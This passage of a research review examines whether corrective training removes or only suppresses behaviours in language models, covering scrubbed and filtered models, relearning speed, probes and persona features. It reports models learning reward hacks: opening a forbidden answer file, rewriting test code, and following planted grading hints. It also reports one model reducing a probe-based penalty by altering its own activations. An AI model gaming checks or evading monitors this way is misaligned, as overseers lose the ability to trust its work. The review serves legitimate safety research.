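### A scrubbed BERT model

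Rosati and colleagues then applied rescaling to a model that had undergone unlearning. They trained BERT-Tiny, a language model with two transformer blocks, to sort news stories into four topics. They then used a method they call scrubbing to make it forget two of the topics, world news and business. Scrubbing trained the model's activations on stories from those topics to resemble its activations on randomly chosen stories from the other two. They measured relearning by the number of updates needed to reach 75 per cent accuracy on the forgotten topics, with a sufficiently low loss.

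| Model | Accuracy, forgotten topics | Accuracy, other topics | Updates to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before scrubbing | 91.7% | 82.4% | 0 |
| Scrubbed, average of three seeds | 53.4% | 96.3% | 252 |
| Scrubbed, one seed | not given | not given | 280 |
| The same model, queries and keys rescaled by 32 | unchanged | unchanged | 25 |
| Pretrained, never trained on these topics | about 50% | 34.1% | 75 |
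| Random weights | 50.0% | 21.7% | more than 1,000 |

The scrubbed model took 280 updates to relearn the topics without the rescaling, more than three times as many as the model that had never learned them, so it would look obstructed or damaged. Rescaling cut this to 25 updates, a third of what the never-trained model needed, so the scrubbed model would then look as if it held a residue. Its outputs and activations were the same in both cases, so a difference in remaining information can't explain the drop.

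The experiment doesn't show whether a residue exists. Rosati and colleagues did not rescale the model that had never learned the topics, and with rescaling it too might have needed fewer than 75 updates. That model also had no training in news classification, so it scored only 34.1 per cent on the other two topics and had to learn the task from the beginning. The scrubbed model may have been faster because it had kept a general ability to classify news. A better control would be a pretrained model taught only the two retained topics and then rescaled over the same range.

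The drop from 280 to 25 comes from a single seed. Both forms also learned fastest at the highest of the three learning rates tested, so a higher rate might have reduced the gap.

Information predicted relearning speed poorly here too. Rosati and colleagues used simple probes on the last layer to estimate that scrubbing lowered the information about the forgotten topics from 0.457 to 0.115 nats, where complete information would be 0.693. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The estimate for random weights was 0.140. By this measure the scrubbed model contained slightly less information about the topics than a random network, yet in its original form it relearned more than three times as fast.

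### The filtered Deep Ignorance models

The same question arises for models that were never trained on the unwanted material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights, some of them on text with documents related to hazardous biology filtered out. They report that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (word pieces) of hazardous-biology text. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps.

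Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the most heavily filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart on multiple-choice questions, for 293 updates at one learning rate. They repeated this after rescaling the queries against the keys, choosing one scale that sped up learning in the filtered model and another that slowed it in the unfiltered model.

| Model | Accuracy, training questions | Accuracy, held-out questions | Median updates to 60% on training questions |
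|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the reported resistance is an artefact of how the weights were scaled, but their results support a weaker conclusion, that comparing one form of each model can't show how much resistance came from filtering. Rescaling brought the filtered model level with the unfiltered one on the training questions, and slowing the unfiltered model reversed the original order. But they never tried to speed up the unfiltered model, which might have put it ahead again. The unfiltered model also still led on the held-out questions, by 60.0 to 54.0 per cent, although there were only 100 of them.

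The questions make the results harder to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of them right, and that three other models could all answer 405 of the 1,273 without seeing the question. Rosati and colleagues used the full set. The filtered model in its original form and the slowed unfiltered model both ended slightly below 46 per cent on the held-out questions, so a model could match either score without knowing any biology. The unfiltered model had scored 52.8 per cent on the full set before any fine-tuning, which suggests that training damaged its slowed form. O'Brien and colleagues had checked whether a filtered model scored low because it was unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions, and found that practice on other subjects raised its scores by only about 2 points. That check doesn't rule out the model learning tricks specific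 to these questions.

The two teams also used different procedures. Rosati and colleagues didn't test whether rescaling speeds up learning from hundreds of millions of tokens of text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack could recover more than theirs did. They do not appear to have published a reply.

Leaving data out of pretraining doesn't by itself make a model slow, in absolute terms, to learn it later. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, left viral proteins out of the pretraining data of models with up to 3 billion weights. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing time even in the largest model, though the cost rose with model size.

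### Comparing the fastest forms

The practical alternative to a guarantee is to search for the fastest relearning in both the corrected model and a clean reference. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) come close to this in *DETER*. They pretrained models with up to about a billion weights on text with medical documents filtered out, and for some models they also periodically raised the loss on medical text during pretraining. For each model, they searched for the learning rate and warm-up (a gradual increase in the rate at the start) that needed the least fine-tuning to bring its loss on medical papers down to that of an unfiltered model.

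| Largest model | Rise in medical loss over the unfiltered model, before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered only | 0.21 | 0.10 million |
| Filtered, then unlearned with RMU | 4.05 | 0.15 million |
| Filtered, with suppression during pretraining | 8.04 | 2.09 million |

The model with suppression needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning as the filtered model, which serves as an approximate clean reference. The extra resistance may be partly obstruction. Suppression may also have removed medical knowledge that the filtered model picked up from ordinary text, since the filtered model's loss was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's. The search covered learning rates and warm-ups but not rescaling, which might still narrow the gap.

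Medical loss before fine-tuning did not reliably predict how quickly models relearned. RMU raised this loss by almost 4 points more than filtering alone but added little resistance to relearning. In a smaller model, two versions of suppression raised the loss by 0.47 and 10.99 but increased the fine-tuning needed by similar factors, 1.66 and 1.62. Nearly all of the second version's extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

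The choice of optimiser can also change how quickly a model relearns. Glarou and Jaggi found that models pretrained with the optimiser Muon relearned more slowly when fine-tuned with AdamW, a variant of Adam. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a method designed to delay relearning by gradient descent. When Adam was used for relearning instead, image generators unlearned with this method recovered about as readily as those unlearned with other methods.

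A weak relearning procedure can make every model look resistant. Chen and colleagues tried five optimiser settings on their unlearned models, and three were useless as tests. Plain stochastic gradient descent, for example, recovered nothing from any model, including the clean reference. Ataee and Triantafillou use a single relearning setting for all their models and claim only that it ranks them at that fixed budget. But the ranking can depend on the setting, as the slowed unfiltered model shows.

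A fastest-form test would have five steps.

1. Choose the relearning data, the level of behaviour that counts as recovery, and how much general ability a model may lose on the way.
2. Make several rescaled copies of the corrected model and the clean reference, and check that their outputs haven't changed.
3. Train every copy with several optimisers, including the one used in pretraining, and over a range of learning rates. If the best rate is at the edge of the range, extend it.
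4. Discard runs that diverge or lose too much general ability. If the clean reference never learns the behaviour, the procedure is too weak.
5. Compare the shortest relearning time for each model.

Both models need the same number of relearning attempts, because the shortest of many noisy times tends to be lower than the shortest of a few. It would be safer to choose the best settings with some random seeds and measure the times with others.

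By this test, the corrected toy model shows no residue, although its faster relearning than the clean reference had suggested one. Tripling b turns the clean reference at (0, 1) into the corrected model at (0, 3), and this requires no knowledge of the behaviour. In their fastest forms, the two models therefore relearn equally fast.

A residue that rescaling can't reproduce needs at least one more weight. Suppose a model returns a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are unrelated inputs of the same typical size, and the behaviour is to return 6x₁. The corrected model has a = 0 and has kept (b₁, b₂) = (3, 0), while the clean reference has a = 0 and (b₁, b₂) = (1, 1). With the best step size, one update fully restores the behaviour in the corrected model but brings the clean reference only to 3x₁ + 3x₂, which removes half the loss. Scaling a against the two b weights doesn't close this gap, because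 it doesn't change the direction of (b₁, b₂), which is already right in the corrected model.

The search can never cover every optimiser and rescaling, so the fastest relearning time found for a model may be longer than the true minimum. A corrected model that appears to relearn no faster than the clean reference may do so under a combination nobody tried. The test also can't separate the effect of a residue from the time spent reversing a suppressed output, so equal times remain ambiguous.

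Developers who keep their weights private may need less than this. They mainly worry that a habit such as special-casing will return during their own later training, and they won't rescale the weights to speed its return. Timing relearning under the procedure they plan to use would give them a useful prediction for that procedure. To use a slow return as evidence that the habit is gone, however, they would still need to compare the forms that relearn fastest.

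## What do these tests find after reward hacking has been trained away?

Researchers have applied only two of these tests, probes and relearning, to models whose training reduced reward hacking or related misbehaviour. Neither has distinguished removal from suppression or obstruction. None of the studies examined here measured the distance between the weights of a model corrected for reward hacking and those of the hacking model, looked for a barrier between the two, estimated the corrected model's curvature or calculated CKA. Some of the studies also prevented the misbehaviour from developing, which provides little evidence about a model that had already learned it.

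### Recognising a hack and being inclined to use it

The clearest probe result comes from Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, by reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model read the numbers from one file, and its prompt gave a range containing the target. A second file contained the target itself, but the prompt told the model not to open it. The model could earn full reward without doing so, because the target was always the lowest number in the range. But within ten updates of ordinary training, the share of attempts in which it opened the forbidden file rose from about 15 to 100 per cent.

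Fel and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty based on activations. They measured the highest activation along a direction associated with hacking in each attempt, and compared it with other attempts at the same problem. An attempt two standard deviations above the average lost up to 0.8 in reward, out of a maximum of 1. Peeking almost disappeared within about ten updates, and by the end of training the models solved 96 to 98 per cent of the problems without peeking.

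To test whether a probe could still detect the hack, the researchers ran transcripts written by the base model (Qwen3.5-9B before this training) through the penalised models. The probe used the activations at the marker that opens each file request to tell forbidden requests from permitted ones. Its accuracy on the base model was 0.98. In one version of the training, the model could reduce the penalty by changing its activations directly as well as by changing what it wrote. The frozen probe's accuracy fell to 0.57 after that version and to between 0.87 and 0.90 after the others. A refitted probe scored 0.97 to 0.98 after every version.

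These high scores may show only that the models can recognise peeking. The base model had already done the peeking in the transcripts, so the probe was never applied to a penalised model as it decided whether to peek. The text before a request may also reveal what is coming. A model that has learned not to open the forbidden file still has to tell it from the permitted one. Fel and colleagues make a similar point about harmful requests, which a model must recognise to refuse. We would therefore expect a score of about 0.97 whether or not the inclination to peek survived.

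Running the same transcripts through a model trained with the forbidden file missing would show how much of the score comes from recognition. The base model can't be used for this comparison because it already peeked in about 15 per cent of its attempts. Training also applied the penalty from the first update, so no model in this experiment first learned to peek every time and then stopped.

Fel and colleagues' chess results are better evidence about inclination. They gave the Countdown models chess puzzles with a forbidden file containing the solution. The base model opened the file in 30 per cent of puzzles and the model trained without a penalty did so in 99 per cent, but the penalised models opened it in at most 0.4 per cent. So the penalty changed a tendency that extends beyond one game. But the results don't show whether that tendency was removed or suppressed, because a general suppression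 of peeking would also carry over to chess.

Learning to hack may barely change how a model represents hacking. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models rewrite the code that tested their programs, and both learned to do so. They then calculated a "shortcut" direction in three versions of each model: the base model, one trained without permission to rewrite the tests, and the one that hacked. Each direction came from pairs of everyday sentences that differ in whether they describe an illegitimate shortcut. The directions in both trained versions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the one in the base model. However, the models did change in how strongly they activated the direction during their own attempts. The strength of this activation distinguished hacking attempts from others with an AUROC of 0.97, while unrelated directions such as verbosity reached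 only 0.51 to 0.57.

None of these versions is a corrected model, but if the base and hacking models share nearly the same direction, a corrected model probably does too, whether the hack is suppressed or gone. A large change in direction would also be hard to interpret. When Fel and colleagues penalised harmful answers in another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, the direction for harmfulness turned by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe still detected harmful text with an AUROC of 0.84, down from 0.87. Measuring how strongly a model activates the direction during its own attempts is more informative, but a model that no longer hacks provides no hacking attempts to measure.

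### How quickly corrected misbehaviour returns

The most detailed evidence on relearning comes from He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. In one experiment, they trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to follow hints planted in multiple-choice questions, such as a line of fake grading code that named a wrong answer. They measured the exploit rate, which is how often a hint made the model switch to the planted answer on questions it answered correctly without one. The rate was 26.1 per cent in the unmodified model and 70.3 per cent after training on 2,000 examples, most of which contained hints.

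The researchers then corrected the model with 1,000 new questions that also contained misleading hints. One method trained it on honest reasoning and correct answers, and another used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. Their own method, PEARL, also used reinforcement learning, but it started some attempts partway through a bad answer written by the misbehaving model and rewarded the model for abandoning that answer. They then fine-tuned the corrected models on either the original kind of bad example or unrelated reasoning problems.

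| Correction | Exploit rate after correction | After 500 bad examples | After 2,000 bad examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

These results lack a clean baseline because they don't include the unmodified model under the same retraining. As a rough comparison, the original training raised the exploit rate to 70.3 per cent with 2,000 examples, while the corrected models reached only 21.8 to 36.3 per cent after retraining on the same number. This suggests that correction added some resistance. However, the original training went through its examples three times, the retraining may not have, and the corrected models started from a much lower rate. The ranking of methods also depends on the model. In the smaller Qwen3-4B,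 training on honest answers held up better than PEARL after 2,000 bad examples.

The rise after unrelated training could be evidence of a residue, because those examples can't teach the model to follow hints. But unrelated training may instead have weakened the correction, letting the model drift back towards the unmodified model's exploit rate of 26.1 per cent without reviving anything the bad examples had taught it.

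He et al.'s other experiment is about emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example starts to misbehave on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 coding answers with hidden security flaws, and it then gave harmful answers to 29.5 per cent of open-ended questions. They corrected the model in several ways and retrained the corrected versions on up to 18,000 examples of insecure code, presumably by repeating the original 6,000. This experiment has a proper comparison, because they gave the same training to a model that had never been misaligned. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

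| Model | Before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Corrected by learning to recognise its own text | 5.2% | 14.1% | 19.9% | 25.7% |
| Corrected with secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Corrected with safe answers | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Corrected by reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
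| Corrected by PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

These results do not show whether training removed the misbehaviour or only blocked it. Most of the corrected models relearned it more slowly than the clean reference, so their training must have added resistance to relearning, which could hide remaining traces of the misbehaviour. General damage is unlikely to explain the PEARL model's result, since that model answered 53.3 per cent of a set of exam questions correctly, compared with 55.2 per cent for the unmodified model. The ranking of the methods in this experiment also stayed the same when He and colleagues varied the learning rate twentyfold, but they did not search for the settings at which each model relearns fastest.

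A better control would be a model that had never been misaligned but had received the same PEARL training. If both models were equally slow to become misaligned when trained on insecure code, the slowness would come from PEARL and would not show whether the corrected model had kept anything from its earlier training. If the corrected model became misaligned sooner, that would be evidence that it had.

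The model that learned to recognise its own text relearned at nearly the same speed as the clean reference, which would be consistent with removal. But before retraining, its answers averaged 63 out of 100 for alignment, compared with 83 for the clean reference, so the two models already behaved differently.

By contrast, the coding model in Beigi and colleagues' experiment resumed hacking much faster than it had first learned to. The studies used different models, behaviours and training methods, so comparing them can't show which correction left more of the original behaviour in the model.

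Whether a hack returns also depends on how much reward honest work earns. In Wu and Tang's experiment, both models tried from the beginning to rewrite the tests, but they usually failed because their new tests contained checks that their own programs couldn't pass. After about ten steps, they turned to solving the problems honestly. After about 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with harmless print statements. An auditor examining them at step 20 might have thought that the hack was disappearing.

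On easier problems, one of the two models never returned to hacking. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models returned to hacking sooner under lower limits. Two models with the same residue could therefore relearn a hack at different speeds if one of them earned more reward without hacking.

### Internal evidence on emergent misalignment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find which features became more active in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. One, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and decreasing it made misaligned models behave better.

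After training on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, 35 steps of training on secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, and 35 steps on correct health advice lowered it to 0.5 per cent. Some kinds of misbehaviour had still not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model trained on secure code was also less likely to write insecure code than the one trained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in the original domain may reverse the bad training, while training in another domain mainly suppresses its wider effects. But training on secure code directly targets the behaviour they measured, so it could also have reduced insecure code by suppressing it.

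The toxic persona feature was also more active in a model trained to hack rewards on coding tasks, even though that model scored zero on the main test of misalignment, so the feature doesn't correspond to one particular disposition. A high reading in a corrected model could be an early warning, but it wouldn't show which behaviour, if any, was about to return.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that a related structure exists before any bad training. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful, and recorded how the activations differed. Answers on four unrelated topics produced overlapping sets of directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while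 removing random directions had almost no effect. Adding them to the original model made as many as 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

If a clean model already has the structure, finding it after correction isn't evidence of a residue. This matters for Nadaf's test for hidden misbehaviour, which edits the weights to clear the directions, then adds them back to the activations with increasing strength. The edited model began to misbehave at the same strength as the unedited one. When Nadaf extracted the directions again, about 97 per cent of what the new directions captured lay in the space the edit was meant to clear. Nadaf concludes that the edit hid the disposition rather than removing it. The result does show that the edit failed to clear the directions, but a model that had never received bad advice would also misbehave if someone added them strongly enough.

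Misbehaviour may return through other features when the ones known to produce it are blocked. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) selected features that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct misbehave when increased and made its misaligned version behave when reversed. They then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while penalising any movement of these features in the harmful direction. Emergent misalignment fell by 93 per cent on average across six subjects, but it returned with longer fine-tuning, and they found signs that the model was now using other features or layers. *BLOCK-EM* tested how to prevent misalignment, not how to correct it, but if a corrected model rerouted in the same way, an auditor who monitored only the original features would miss it. Nadaf similarly found that removing the persona directions from an already misaligned model's activations reduced its misalignment by only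 36 per cent.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how stable these effects are. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misbehaviour fell sharply after about 40 safe examples and stayed low during the second round of risky advice, which looked like strong resistance to relearning. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, the second round made the model misbehave again, and they report that the rapid initial fall in misbehaviour also largely disappeared. A similar mismatch could affect other relearning experiments, such as He and colleagues' study, where the safe answers averaged about 300 words and the retraining examples were code.

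Rao and colleagues also found no signal in the weights that reliably accompanied misbehaviour. Every five steps, they compared the direction the trained weights had just moved with the direction the weights moved next. A sharp turn appeared around step 200 of the first round, but it didn't coincide with a change in behaviour, and no similar turn appeared in later rounds. The size of the gradients didn't reliably track misbehaviour either. These findings count against tests based on how the weights move during training, but not against the persona features, which are measurements of activations.

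Other weight-space evidence on misbehaviour is indirect. Nadaf measured curvature before any bad training and found that the loss curved about seven times as sharply along the weight directions that misaligned models use as along random ones. High curvature in those directions after correction could therefore be left over from the original model rather than a sign that someone had obstructed relearning. Fel and colleagues compared two models trained on the same preference data, one with a penalty that kept it from becoming more sycophantic (more ready to give in when a user objects). Copying five consecutive layers from the penalised model into the other achieved up to 76 per cent of the reduction in sycophancy. This locates the weights responsible for much of the reduction, but it can't show what a correction leaves behind, because the penalised model never learned the extra sycophancy.

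### One hack and four models

The evidence lacks an experiment in which the researchers know from the start what each model contains. Peeking in Countdown would be a suitable hack, because a log of opened files records it without a judge and ordinary training produces it within ten updates. All the models would start from the same base weights. Qwen3.5-9B already peeks in about 15 per cent of its attempts, so the experiment would need a base model that almost never does.

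| Model | Training on Countdown | What follows | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hacked | forbidden file missing | corrective training of the upper layers | it never learned the hack |
| Suppressed | forbidden file present, with training confined to the lower layers | corrective training of the upper layers | every change that produced the hack is still there |
| Obstructed | same as the suppressed model | the same correction, then function-preserving rescaling | it has the same residue but is harder to train |
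| Retrained | fresh start from the base weights, with the file missing | nothing | it never learned the hack and has no added resistance |

If the never-hacked model, like the suppressed one, were trained only in its lower layers, the two would have the same history except for the hack. Comparing them would then show the effect of the residue. Comparing the never-hacked model with the retrained one would show how much resistance the correction adds on its own, which He and colleagues' results leave open. Each model would need several random seeds, and all the resulting models should solve the problems honestly at about the same rate before testing begins.

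The researchers would then run every test on all four models: distance and straight paths to the hacking model, curvature, frozen and refitted probes, CKA, and relearning. A test that detects the residue should give similar results for the suppressed and obstructed models, and those results should differ from the ones for the two clean models. Distance and curvature would probably fail, since rescaling can change both without affecting the residue. A probe refitted on shared transcripts would probably score about 0.97 on all four models, which would confirm that it detects recognition.

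A model's inclination to open the forbidden file has to be measured differently. The researchers could record the probability each model assigns to opening it, just before the model's first file request. This can reveal differences between the models even if none of them opens the file. They could also compare how strongly each model must be steered before it starts to open the file.

For the relearning test, researchers would restore the forbidden file and keep the problems equally difficult, so that honest work earns each model similar rewards. They should also train copies of each model on a few transcripts that include peeking, in case some models never try the hack on their own. Transcripts with and without peeking should be the same length. As with any relearning test, the comparison should use whichever form of retraining brings the hack back fastest in each model.

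The suppressed model is artificial, because ordinary correction changes all the layers and could spread the suppression among them. Testing a fifth model, corrected in the ordinary way, would show whether the tests that worked on the other four agree with one another when nobody knows in advance whether the behaviour was removed or blocked.
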